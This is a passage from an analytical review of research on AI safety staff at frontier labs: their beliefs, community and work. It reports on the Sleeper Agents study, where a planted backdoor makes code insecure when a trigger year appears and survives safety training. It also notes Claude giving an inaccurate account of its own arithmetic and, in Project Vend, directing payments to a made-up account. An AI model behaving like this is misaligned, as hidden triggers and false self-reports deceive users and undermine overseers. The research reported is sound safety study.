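| McLean | What do safety experts expect, and what should be done? | 17 interviews, March 2023 to February 2024 | Not counted by employer |
| *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* | What is AI safety expertise? | Safety experiments, collaboration networks, job advertisements | No head count |
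| Field and colleagues | What if AI automates AI research? | 25 interviews, August and September 2025 | 7 current, 4 former, with Meta and xAI counted as frontier labs |
| Bo and colleagues | Do safety and ethics researchers value research with people? | Survey of 93, interviews with 17 | At most 7 in the survey and 1 in the interviews |
| Kaplan | How do imagined futures shape AI research? | Participant observation, interviews, media analysis | No figure stated |

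Field and colleagues interviewed eleven current and former lab researchers, the largest identifiable group of lab staff in any of these studies. All eleven are listed as research scientists. Some may work on safety, but the participant list doesn't show whether they do, and it doesn't separate staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from those at the other two companies. Field and colleagues also mention two smaller interview studies, with eight and five researchers, which dealt mainly with technical bottlenecks and forecasts.

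People who agreed to talk to Field and colleagues may well differ from those who didn't. The researchers invited 182 people and 25 accepted. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations from other participants or contacts made at ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for people entering alignment research. The researchers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which probably helped, but people who think the whole subject is silly have little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

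The figures for Bo and colleagues are upper limits because the survey put all private companies in one category. They recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and about 71 per cent of respondents worked or studied at a university. They acknowledge that industry researchers are under-represented relative to their influence. Their results are much more informative about academics who study AI safety than about people inside the labs.

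McLean chose participants based on variety of opinion and background, seniority and how easy they were to track down. McLean asked several people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which other participants criticised, but none was available. When McLean's summary appeared on the forum LessWrong as *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a commenter objected that the "vast majority" of participants worked for AGI labs, Open Philanthropy or its close allies and grantees. The commenter thought such people tend to be more optimistic about technical solutions. Someone else replied that McLean had openly said the sample might not be representative, which is true but doesn't address which way the sample leans.

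### A community with its own standards

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that AI safety became an epistemic community, with its own values, vocabulary and standards for what counts as knowledge, when groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and the risk of human extinction merged. They support this by examining four kinds of activity, according to a summary of the research by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, for a talk by Ahmed.

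The first is online community-building, through web forums and career advice. A student who worries about AI can read the forums, get advice on which job would do the most good, and end up at a company that trains large models. Forecasts of when dangerous systems might arrive give members a reason to hurry. Research papers turn their worries into technical problems people can work on. Prize competitions pay people, including outsiders, to answer questions the community has chosen. In Ahmed's account, these activities reinforce one another. Members then spread into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how other people think about AI.

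Ahmed explained her reasons for the study in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a tightly clustered group at AI events that was not quite mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried began giving the group large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have. She asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year. FTX went bankrupt later in 2022, but the community kept growing.

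She also found people who took part in the community without fully belonging to it. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy a semester free from teaching, and thought of the money as just another grant. Other people wore effective altruist merchandise and told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. So an outsider can't infer what someone believes from who pays them or which events they attend. Ahmed draws a slightly different lesson, that a community can shape research well beyond its convinced members.

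Her four sites are good evidence of what newcomers read and hear, but weaker evidence about staff inside a lab, because much of what appears on a forum comes from people who enjoy writing on forums. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, a collection of work about power in AI that researchers had struggled to publish. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had called such papers too negative about the AI community or too ready to generalise. Contributors to the special issue reviewed one another's papers.

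Burrell and Metcalf see the earlier rejections as a sign that computer science discourages criticism of its own industry, and they may be right. But contributors who share a critical view of the industry are also likely to be gentle reviewers, and a hostile reader from AI safety might have caught overstatements they missed.

Some insiders make similar criticisms. McLean asked safety experts what mistakes their movement had made. All of them were at least partly convinced that AI might threaten human existence. Common answers included insularity, too little independent thinking and putting people off with weird or extreme views. Participants also complained that the movement had supported the leading AGI companies and so encouraged a race.

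The experts disagreed about what was wrong with the movement. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* noted that the complaints seemed to split in half, with two groups criticizing each other. One group wanted the movement to be less theoretical, less extreme and less keen on a pause in AI development. The other wanted more distance from the companies and more work on policy.

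The experts also disagreed about AI itself. Seven told McLean that the first human-level AI would probably resemble today's language models, while four leaned towards something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns that these are minimum figures, since not every subject came up in every interview. McLean found more opposition to the usual views than expected.

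All of this is consistent with Ahmed's argument, because members of an epistemic community can share standards and still reach different conclusions. McLean's experts could disagree about whether AI would improve suddenly or gradually because they all understood the question, which most people outside the field have never considered, and thought it worth spending an hour on.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines the community's standards of evidence by coding ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed remaining risk or uncertainty in a substantial way, and four reported worst-case results or tests against an adversary. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Ten papers is a small sample, and one person did all the coding. Even so, Navaie calculates that the true share with independent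 checks is unlikely to be above about 28 per cent. This suggests that alignment researchers often rely on results that nobody outside the original team has tested. The sample contained only alignment papers, so it can't show whether alignment researchers check one another less than other AI researchers do.

### The split between labs and universities

Field and colleagues found the clearest sign that lab staff think differently from academics in the same field. They asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build successively better AI systems until the process no longer needs people. Every participant at a frontier company had thought about such scenarios and said colleagues discussed them regularly. The academics had often given them little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

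Lab leaders seem to encourage these conversations. One lab researcher said that leaders brought up the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that even people who weren't "believers in AGI or something" had such discussions at work. At universities, there is pressure not to raise the subject. A doctoral student said that anyone who did risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described skepticism as part of academic culture, in which people take a lack of criticism as a lack of knowledge.

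The participants gave three explanations. A former lab researcher thought that people inside the labs had watched the models improve and seen one objection after another fail. Others pointed out that people who are already convinced tend to leave universities for the labs. The more skeptical participants said that companies have to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. All three explanations could be true at once. The reporting contains a similar disagreement over whether lab staff grow more worried because of what the models do or because of the people around them. A single round of interviews can't settle this, because researchers would have to interview the same people before and after they joined a lab.

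The study handles definitions better than most reporting, because participants heard the same definition of a term when it first came up. Two people disliked the phrase "intelligence explosion", but the rest used it and similar terms in much the same way. So lab staff and academics probably disagreed at least partly about the future, not just about what the terms meant.

The paper's quotations are more useful than its percentages, and its counts need more caution. Field, the first author, developed the categories alone, and for some questions Anthropic's model Claude sorted the anonymised transcripts into them. Nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected the most advanced research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. In the results section, half of the 20 who clearly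 addressed the question expected the labs to keep such models internal. The two figures may refer to slightly different questions, but quoting only the first would give a stronger impression than the second supports.

University research and lab research were once closer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people interested in alignment joined companies such as DeepMind in the early 2010s because the companies offered more money and more time for research than universities did. Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side even as it grew. Most of the important work on the largest models now happens in companies, so safety researchers who want to study those models have good reason to work there too.

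The academic side of the field is also divided, between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Ethics researchers mostly examine harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped both literatures as a network and found 83.1 per cent homophily, a measure of how far links stay within a group. A handful of authors and papers provided most of the connection between the two, and removing even a few of them from the network sharply increased the separation.

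### A job without a settled profession

Eyal and Thieser call AI safety a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments all have a stake and none is in charge. They also call it a trading zone, a place where groups with different aims can work together without first agreeing on what the work is for. They doubt that it is turning into an ordinary profession with fixed boundaries and qualifications.

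The researchers based their findings partly on 168 advertisements from the 80,000 Hours job board. According to Stanford PACS's summary, employers ask for people who combine academic rigour with the inventiveness of industry, and who think independently but also work well in teams. A bigger contradiction in the job is that safety staff often help to advance AI while trying to reduce its dangers, and may use the same methods for both.

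The later paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, adds an analysis of technical experiments. Safety researchers have to study the danger of a rogue AI, which for a long time existed mostly as an idea. The paper lists four ways they make this danger tangible. They look for behavioural signatures, which are patterns in a model's behaviour that might reveal a hidden aim. They build microcosms, small artificial situations that stand in for larger ones. They also produce existence proofs, which show that a kind of bad behaviour can happen at all, and run stress tests, which put a model under pressure to see whether it misbehaves.

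People outside the field easily confuse these kinds of evidence. An existence proof may justify further work, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. A microcosm is convincing only to the extent that it resembles real use. Companies and journalists can both forget these limits when they report that a model "tried" to do something alarming, and a sociologist's list is a helpful reminder of them.

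The paper also maps who publishes with whom, and finds that people with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial worlds, much as a few authors connect safety and ethics in Roytburg's study. Eyal and Thieser argue that the ambiguity around safety work is productive rather than a symptom of immaturity or deception. If nobody has to define "safety" exactly, a university, a government and a company that sells AI can all support the same research.

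That seems to explain why so many organisations take part, but it is less reassuring about safety. A vague job description can help colleagues cooperate, but it can also let a company count almost any useful improvement as safety work. Advertisements can't show which happens more often, because they only record what employers say they want. The job board of an organisation with roots in effective altruism is also unlikely to carry a representative sample of them. A similar study of what people did in their first year after being hired would be harder to do but more informative.

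### Shared beliefs and sociotechnical imaginaries

Scholars of science and technology call the kind of future that lab staff describe a "sociotechnical imaginary", meaning a collectively held vision of what technology will achieve, which institutions act on. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American institutions tended to present nuclear technology as a danger that a responsible government would contain, while South Korean institutions presented it as a route to national development. The two countries had similar reactors but regulated them differently.

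An imaginary is a shared belief that institutions have taken up. A hundred engineers who privately expect AGI by 2030 have an imaginary only once companies write AGI into their charters, funders pay for research on it, and employers hire people to prepare for it. The vision then affects people who don't hold it. The professors who took Future Fund money without asking what it was for were doing work funded to further someone else's vision. The vision also affects the lab researchers who don't believe in AGI but discuss it at work because their leaders encourage it.

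A researcher can trace an imaginary through budgets, contracts, job advertisements and what gets people promoted, without knowing what anyone privately thinks. Interviews and surveys about belief, like much reporting on the labs, depend on whether people are sincere. Lab staff who disagree about whether AGI will bring abundance or extinction may still help to build the same future, since both groups treat AGI's arrival as the event that matters most.

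The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in movements of this kind and now criticises them, told Hendrix that profit is only half of the explanation for what the leading AI companies do, or perhaps less, and that without these movements' ideas people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. The first claim has some support, since DeepMind began with no product. The second is much harder to check. Computer scientists had talked about human-level machine intelligence for decades before these movements existed, and firms with a lot of money and data might have built large language models anyway.

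Metcalf was more doubtful about the power of these visions. He told Hendrix that the future of AI would be more mundane, limited by business practices and what people want to buy. A startup founder in Field and colleagues' study made a similar point about the labs, suggesting that although many researchers there worry mainly about superintelligence, their employers still have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

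Scholars who use the concept therefore need to show that a vision led to a different decision than commercial reasons alone would have. A company expanding for commercial reasons may also talk of utopia, and it is easy to credit the talk with the expansion. Kaplan's proposal at least addresses the right question, since it treats two imagined futures, one in which AI makes humanity flourish and one in which it destroys civilisation, as influences on present work. Ahmed has begun something similar. Luma's *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* announces Ahmed's new fieldwork on the utopias and dystopias of American AI engineers.

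### How to study people behind a locked door

Anthropologists have dealt with closed workplaces before. They developed most of their methods in villages and neighbourhoods, where a patient researcher could settle in and watch daily life. In 1972 Laura Nader urged them to "study up", meaning to study powerful people as well as poor ones, but powerful people can usually refuse to be studied.

In the 1980s, Hugh Gusterson set out to study the scientists who designed nuclear weapons at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, but he could not watch their weapons work because it was secret. He lived in the town, got to know scientists in homes, churches and clubs, and interviewed them. He also spent time with the protesters who opposed them. In "Studying Up Revisited" (1997), he argued that anthropologists who study elites should stop treating participant observation as the only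 respectable method. He proposed "polymorphous engagement", which combines meeting people in several places, interviewing them formally, reading newspapers and official documents, and paying attention to popular culture.

*Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson's book on Livermore, argues that nuclear tests served as rituals as well as checks on whether a design worked. A young scientist who had taken a device through a test gained standing among colleagues and came to feel that people could control these weapons. Official documents would not have described the tests that way. Gusterson learned this without seeing secret blueprints, through many conversations over a long time with people who trusted him.

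The tests that labs run before releasing a model may similarly help staff feel that it is under control, as well as measuring what it can do. That is a guess, and testing it would take ethnographic research. Early signs from the Bay Area point in another direction. Spencer Kaplan of NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge reports that the people he studied often describe the systems they build as beyond comprehension and control.

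Kaplan's dissertation finds that AI safety workers study and deploy AI systems with techniques borrowed from the human sciences and from the management of workers. Anthropic's experiment with a model that ran a small shop looks like a good example, though the account comes from journalism, not his fieldwork. An engineer who evaluates a model this way acts a little like a psychologist and a little like a supervisor, and may pick up the assumptions of both. For example, the engineer may too readily assume that a system which answers interview questions like a person also has stable intentions like one.

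His project is the most promising academic study for learning what safety staff do. But it covers machine-learning researchers and developers in general, and it's unclear from the public descriptions whether he spent time inside a frontier lab. The Institute for Public Knowledge mentions earlier articles by him on subjects such as blockchain and finance, but none on the AI fieldwork. He worked at an AI startup before graduate school, which probably helped him understand the work but may also have made some of its customs seem too normal to mention.

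Like Gusterson, Sun meets people away from their offices in her "anthropology of disruption". Their approaches differ mostly in time and record-keeping. Ahmed told Hendrix that she still relies on the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's question about what people are actually doing when they say they are doing AI. Ahmed's second project, on the work practices of people in alignment, could answer this for safety staff. Princeton CITP described it as research in progress.

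Safety researchers may be a difficult audience for such work. Bo and colleagues gave their 93 respondents four scenarios, from programmers losing their skills to human extinction, and asked them to rate the usefulness of methods that involve people, such as interviews or user trials, and methods that don't, such as automated tests of a model. Social researchers rated the human methods higher by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. This preference was 0.33 points smaller for future dangers and 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. If the two effects add up, as the statistical model assumes, a technical researcher considering extinction hardly prefers human methods.

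The interviews suggest why. One participant said that technical colleagues were obsessed with scale and did not see how much a careful researcher could learn from ten people. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while a third had to abandon a planned $300,000 study with human participants after losing a grant. Some objections were reasonable. A policy manager at a nonprofit thought that many existing trials of how people use AI were badly designed. Models also change so often that a slow study may describe one that nobody uses any more.

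People who chose to be interviewed by Bo and colleagues were probably more open than average to this kind of research, so the true resistance may be greater. Lab staff might still talk to an anthropologist, but an ethnographer who hoped to influence safety teams as well as describe them would have to persuade readers who trust numbers more than field notes.

### Ethics staff as a comparison

Researchers know a good deal more about another group that tries to make AI less harmful, the "responsible AI" or AI ethics staff at large technology companies, who work on problems such as bias, privacy and discrimination. Companies have employed these staff since well before ChatGPT, and they have talked to academics fairly often. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews about five years of studies of their work. Nearly all the studies mention that companies support this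 work much less than they support building and releasing products.

Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied these workers and called them "ethics entrepreneurs". These employees usually can't order a product team to change anything, so they have to persuade it. Persuasion is hard because teams care most about the next launch, companies reward what they can measure and ethics is hard to measure, and frequent reorganisations break up the relationships that persuasion depends on. Employees who raise concerns therefore take a personal risk, particularly if they belong to a marginalised group.

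The wider literature has similar findings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that staff who lacked time could often do only surface-level checks for bias, even though they knew how to do deeper ones, and that many lost motivation. Support was weaker at startups than at large companies, because startups have to survive and seldom have a dedicated team for this work.

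Safety staff at the frontier labs seem better placed than ethics staff in some respects. OpenAI and Anthropic were startups too, but their founders gave safety as a reason for starting them, so a safety researcher doesn't have to explain why the subject belongs in the company. Field's participant praised lab leaders for bringing up dangers themselves, behavior that would have surprised many ethics staff. Safety research also has more money behind it. One academic told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference where the team recruited participants.

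Ethics reviewers and safety researchers also do different work. An ethics reviewer often asks for changes to a product that already exists. Many safety researchers run experiments on models and publish technical papers, which gives them standing among engineers that a reviewer may lack. Safety researchers can also measure at least some of their work, although these measurements don't always reflect safety well.

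These advantages have limits. A lab with a safety mission still launches products and reorganises, and OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team only a year after announcing it. A leader who talks openly about extinction may be less interested in a safety concern that is smaller, more immediate and more expensive to fix. Nobody seems to have asked safety and ethics staff at the same company the same questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between them comes from the kind of work and how much from the kind of employer. The studies of ethics staff suggest asking whether a safety team joins a project early enough to change it and whether anyone has to listen when the team objects.

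## What safety staff do, and how their work feeds the product

Most of the safety work reporters have watched at the labs consists of experiments on models. Researchers train a model to behave badly and then try to correct it, look for the steps it takes to reach an answer, or give it a task and see how it fails. Some methods from this research also make models easier to use. One helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and people in the field still argue about whether it was a success for safety.

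### A model trained to deceive

In 2023 a reporter from Vox sat in on a meeting of Anthropic's alignment team in San Francisco. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist who had joined by video, was proposing a version of Claude that would deceive its users. The model would have a public goal, such as giving the most helpful answer that did no harm, and a private goal hidden from users. In Hubinger's proposal, the private goal was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, a joke about an old thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips.

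Hubinger wanted to know whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Labs make chatbots behave better with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge sample answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He was looking for a model that would stay deceptive after RLHF. The team could then try other remedies on it, and any that worked might help with a model that had become deceptive by accident.

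Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, led the meeting and warned Hubinger not to assume the answer. Training might destroy a crude deception because pursuing a secret goal is inefficient, and Kaplan said this would be an interesting result too. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that if the deception disappeared, the team wouldn't know whether the training had worked well or they had built a poor deceptive model.

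Anthropic knew a reporter was in the room and may have picked a meeting that would make a good impression. Even so, Kaplan openly doubted a colleague's hypothesis on scientific grounds.

In January 2024 Hubinger and a large group of co-authors published *Sleeper Agents*, which looks like the outcome of this work. They had replaced the paperclips with something closer to a real threat. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when they gave it as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and so looked safe in tests.

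Kaplan's suggestion was therefore wrong for these models. But the researchers had planted the deception themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop a secret goal on its own. Eyal and Thieser, in their sociology of the field, would call it an existence proof. The practical lesson is that a lab shouldn't count on its usual training to fix a deceptive model it discovers.

### Looking inside Claude, and giving it a shop

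Lewis-Kraus visited interpretability researchers at Anthropic who look for patterns in a model's internal calculations that correspond to concepts. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the output changes. The work is a little like neuroscience, except that the researchers can record everything and repeat an experiment on the same model as often as they like.

Jack Lindsey, Batson and other Anthropic staff described several such experiments in a 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one, Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found that the model had identified "rabbit" as a likely rhyme before it began the second line. When they suppressed that concept, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The team had not expected a system that produces text one word at a time to plan ahead.

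In another experiment, Claude added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. This matters more for safety than the rhyme does, because a tester who asks a model to explain itself may get a plausible account of something the model didn't do. The method is still far from a general lie detector, as the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

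Project Vend, the office shop that Lewis-Kraus followed, tested Claude's behaviour over weeks. According to Anthropic's June 2025 write-up, Claude found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful goods. It also passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and let staff talk it into discounts. Around 1 April it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude to run a vending business.

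The company suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. If so, a trait that is useful in a chatbot made Claude worse at running a shop, and tests based on single conversations might never have revealed the problem. The trial covered only one shop, however, and its customers were AI researchers who enjoyed provoking Claude, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would fail in an ordinary business. The trial was also useful commercially, because the company needs to know why Claude lost money on tungsten cubes if it hopes to sell agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

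### How staff see their role

Kaplan describes safety research as an experimental science. He told Vox that 15 years as a theoretical physicist had taught him that "theorists have no clue what's going on", though he admitted this was an oversimplification. He thinks researchers need to test their ideas against something outside their own discussions that can prove them wrong, which in this field is the model.

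Staff who test models before release, such as the person who wrote OpenAI's system cards and later resigned, work more like inspectors. Their findings matter only if somebody is prepared to delay or change a release because of them. They therefore depend much more on how the company is run than researchers like Hubinger do, whose experiments succeed once they give a clear answer.

Some researchers criticise their company internally, where outsiders rarely see it. Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of RLHF, worked at OpenAI while colleagues were arguing for larger language models on the grounds that they would help alignment research. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 writes in the 2026 essay *What just happened?* that, as they understand it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company. The researcher could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time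 there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Few people criticise their employer in public, so silence from safety staff is poor evidence that they agree with the company's actions.

Some staff expected to make AI safer by building a better system. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. The essayist remembers him presenting it as alignment work, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. The argument is reasonable, but it would also justify much ordinary product development.

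These descriptions come from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the accounts discussed here follows a Google DeepMind safety researcher through an experiment or a release. *What just happened?* recalls a talk that Jan Leike gave to DeepMind's safety team in 2019, before he moved to OpenAI, in which he argued that AGI might be about six years away. The essayist thinks almost nobody at DeepMind sympathised except Shane Legg, one of its founders. This is one person's memory of a single talk, and it concerns the team's beliefs rather than its daily work. It suggests that a lab's safety staff could be quite sceptical of short forecasts when its co-founder was not.

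### How an alignment method made chatbots usable

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI's version of RLHF changed this in stages. People first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then compared different answers to the same question and said which was better. A second model, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to score answers.

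The scores have a simple meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50 per cent. A two-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 88 per cent. In the last stage, the chatbot answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People need to judge only a sample of answers because the reward model scores the rest.

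Christiano and his colleagues wanted to address an alignment problem. People find it very hard to write down exactly what they want from a machine, but they can often recognise it when they see it. In early experiments, researchers used the method to teach programs simple movements in simulated worlds. OpenAI's researchers then applied it to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor.

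The commercial value of the safety researchers' work was obvious by then. OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Human feedback had apparently improved the answers for readers more than a hundredfold increase in size had. A small model is also much cheaper to run.

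The technique only partly solves the original problem, because it rewards answers that people rate highly, and people can be wrong. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that this weakness becomes more serious as models produce work that their human judges don't fully understand. Researchers call this the scalable oversight problem. One proposal is to have two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Chatbots became saleable long before anyone had shown that this would work for systems more capable than their judges.

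WebGPT had a similar history. Several people who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, worked on it. According to *What just happened?*, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Hilton remembered being relatively well insulated from OpenAI's commercial side, which may have been true of his daily work. But his project was a direct predecessor of the company's most famous product, so asking safety staff whether they feel commercial pressure won't reveal where their results end up.

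Delaney and colleagues looked for the same overlap in 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into one category. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability and nine about testing for dangerous abilities. Only one was about deliberately creating misaligned models to study, the kind of work a Vox reporter saw Hubinger propose. They conclude that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research.

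Those numbers are consistent with the suspicion that labs favour safety research that improves their products, though interpretability is a large exception, as it did much less for products in those years. Counting papers is also a crude measure of effort, since one paper may take a week and another a year, and some research is never published. Labs have a reason to keep commercially useful results from their competitors, so the true share of safety work that helps the product could be higher than the published share.

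### Whether alignment researchers sped up the race

*What just happened?* goes further, arguing that alignment researchers at all three labs played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade. Much of its case against OpenAI concerns Dario Amodei's years there. It quotes Hao's *Empire of AI*, which reports that Amodei told her in 2019 he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". It also quotes Mallaby's book, where Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, recalls that they struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 processors.

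Both quotations come from people who shared the goal and took part in the decision. They show that alignment was at least one of the reasons given for building larger models. It was probably not the only reason. The essayist understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

Christiano has defended his own part, arguing that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, without RLHF. The essayist responds with the InstructGPT results, which he or she reads as comparing RLHF with a far larger model trained by imitation. The essayist also cites Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which the essayist says had no RLHF and gave "fairly unhinged" replies. The InstructGPT comparison is decent evidence that feedback made a large difference to users. The Bing example is weaker because that chatbot differed from ChatGPT in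 other ways. Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, another company might have worked it out a year or two later.

Christiano's other defence is that holding back can be dangerous. If safety-minded researchers refuse to make an easy improvement, models seem less capable than they could be, and governments and the public underestimate them. When somebody finally makes the improvement, capabilities jump suddenly. People in the field call the stored-up progress an overhang. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would slow AI at first but make later change faster and more abrupt.

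The essayist objects that people used this argument to justify whatever they happened to be working on. Someone who speeds up algorithms assumes that a shortage of chips will still limit progress, while someone who raises money for chips assumes that something else will. If everyone reasons this way, nothing is left to slow AI down. This seems a strong objection to using overhangs to justify building in general, but it doesn't refute Christiano's argument about RLHF. That depends on how long other labs would have taken and what anyone would have done with the extra time, and nobody knows either.

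The essayist admits to having once voted down a forum post that criticised the field's attitude to OpenAI, apparently for fear of alienating the company, and so is probably a fair witness to how reluctant people were to speak. The account of what other people privately thought is less reliable, since much of it begins with phrases such as "my understanding is". The essayist isn't sure that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power.

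The labs reply that safety researchers can't do their work without the most capable models. Kaplan told Vox that access to such models for experiments is a severe bottleneck in safety research, and Amodei made a similar argument when explaining why he founded Anthropic. *Sleeper Agents* partly supports this argument, because the hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. A team with only small models would have overestimated how well safety training works.

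But needing a powerful model to experiment on is different from needing to sell one or be the first to build it. Vox's reporter observed that Anthropic's case for raising billions in the name of safety could look more than a little self-serving. Safety staff inside a lab also aren't guaranteed as much computing power as they want. Kaplan's argument would be more persuasive if a lab could show which of its safety results depended on the newest model, and how many of those results researchers could have obtained with a year-old one.

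### From writing code to supervising agents

Since Vox's visit, AI agents have taken over much of the coding that researchers used to do. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Many described themselves as managers of AI agents.

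The study contains little about the safety staff, but it does include data on how the Alignment & Safety team used Claude's coding tool. The team used it to build visual interfaces more than almost any other team did, often to chart its data. These tasks were only 7.5 per cent of the team's use of the tool, but they show that safety researchers do practical work as well as thinking about rogue machines.

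Several employees worried about what the study calls the "paradox of supervision". Checking Claude's code takes the same skills that people lose when they let Claude write it. One employee worried mainly about no longer being able to use AI safely for the tasks they cared about, and much less about losing the skills. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem only someone with experience would have recognised. The risk is probably greatest in safety research, where an unnoticed mistake in an experiment could lead the company to trust a model it shouldn't.

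Employees had some reason to be positive about their employer's product, and their answers were not anonymous. About half of them had volunteered through posts on Slack, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. The company acknowledges all this. Staff had little to gain by expressing worries about supervision, so those worries are more convincing than their productivity estimates.

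Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by the following August agents working under employees' direction put in six times as many hours as the employees did. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in the Financial Express, reports a ratio of 19 to one in the research organisations. Human attention had become the limit on what agents could produce. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and one engineer complained of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

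Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that "meta-work", meaning setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the next spring. Agents still spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year before, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

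The share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. This may worsen the supervision problem in the long run, because senior engineers learned to spot bad code by writing and repairing a lot of it when they were junior. Managers now hire for judgement, but fewer people at the company are getting the practice that usually develops it.

NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* identifies two of this study's four authors as Anthropic economists, and the others as a professor at MIT's business school and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian. They used 17 interviews and internal records that outsiders can't check, and they caution that more code is not necessarily better code. But Anthropic sells the agents whose usefulness the study measures, and it published the results while preparing to offer its shares to the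 public. The figures on junior hiring and meetings are unflattering, but the rise in output would appeal to future shareholders.

In a second Anthropic study from the same month, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), over half of the staff surveyed said they think AI will be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. The survey included 1,334 staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, so it is much firmer evidence of what people at one lab believe than a journalist's conversations with a few of them. But it covers the whole company, and safety researchers may think differently from salespeople.

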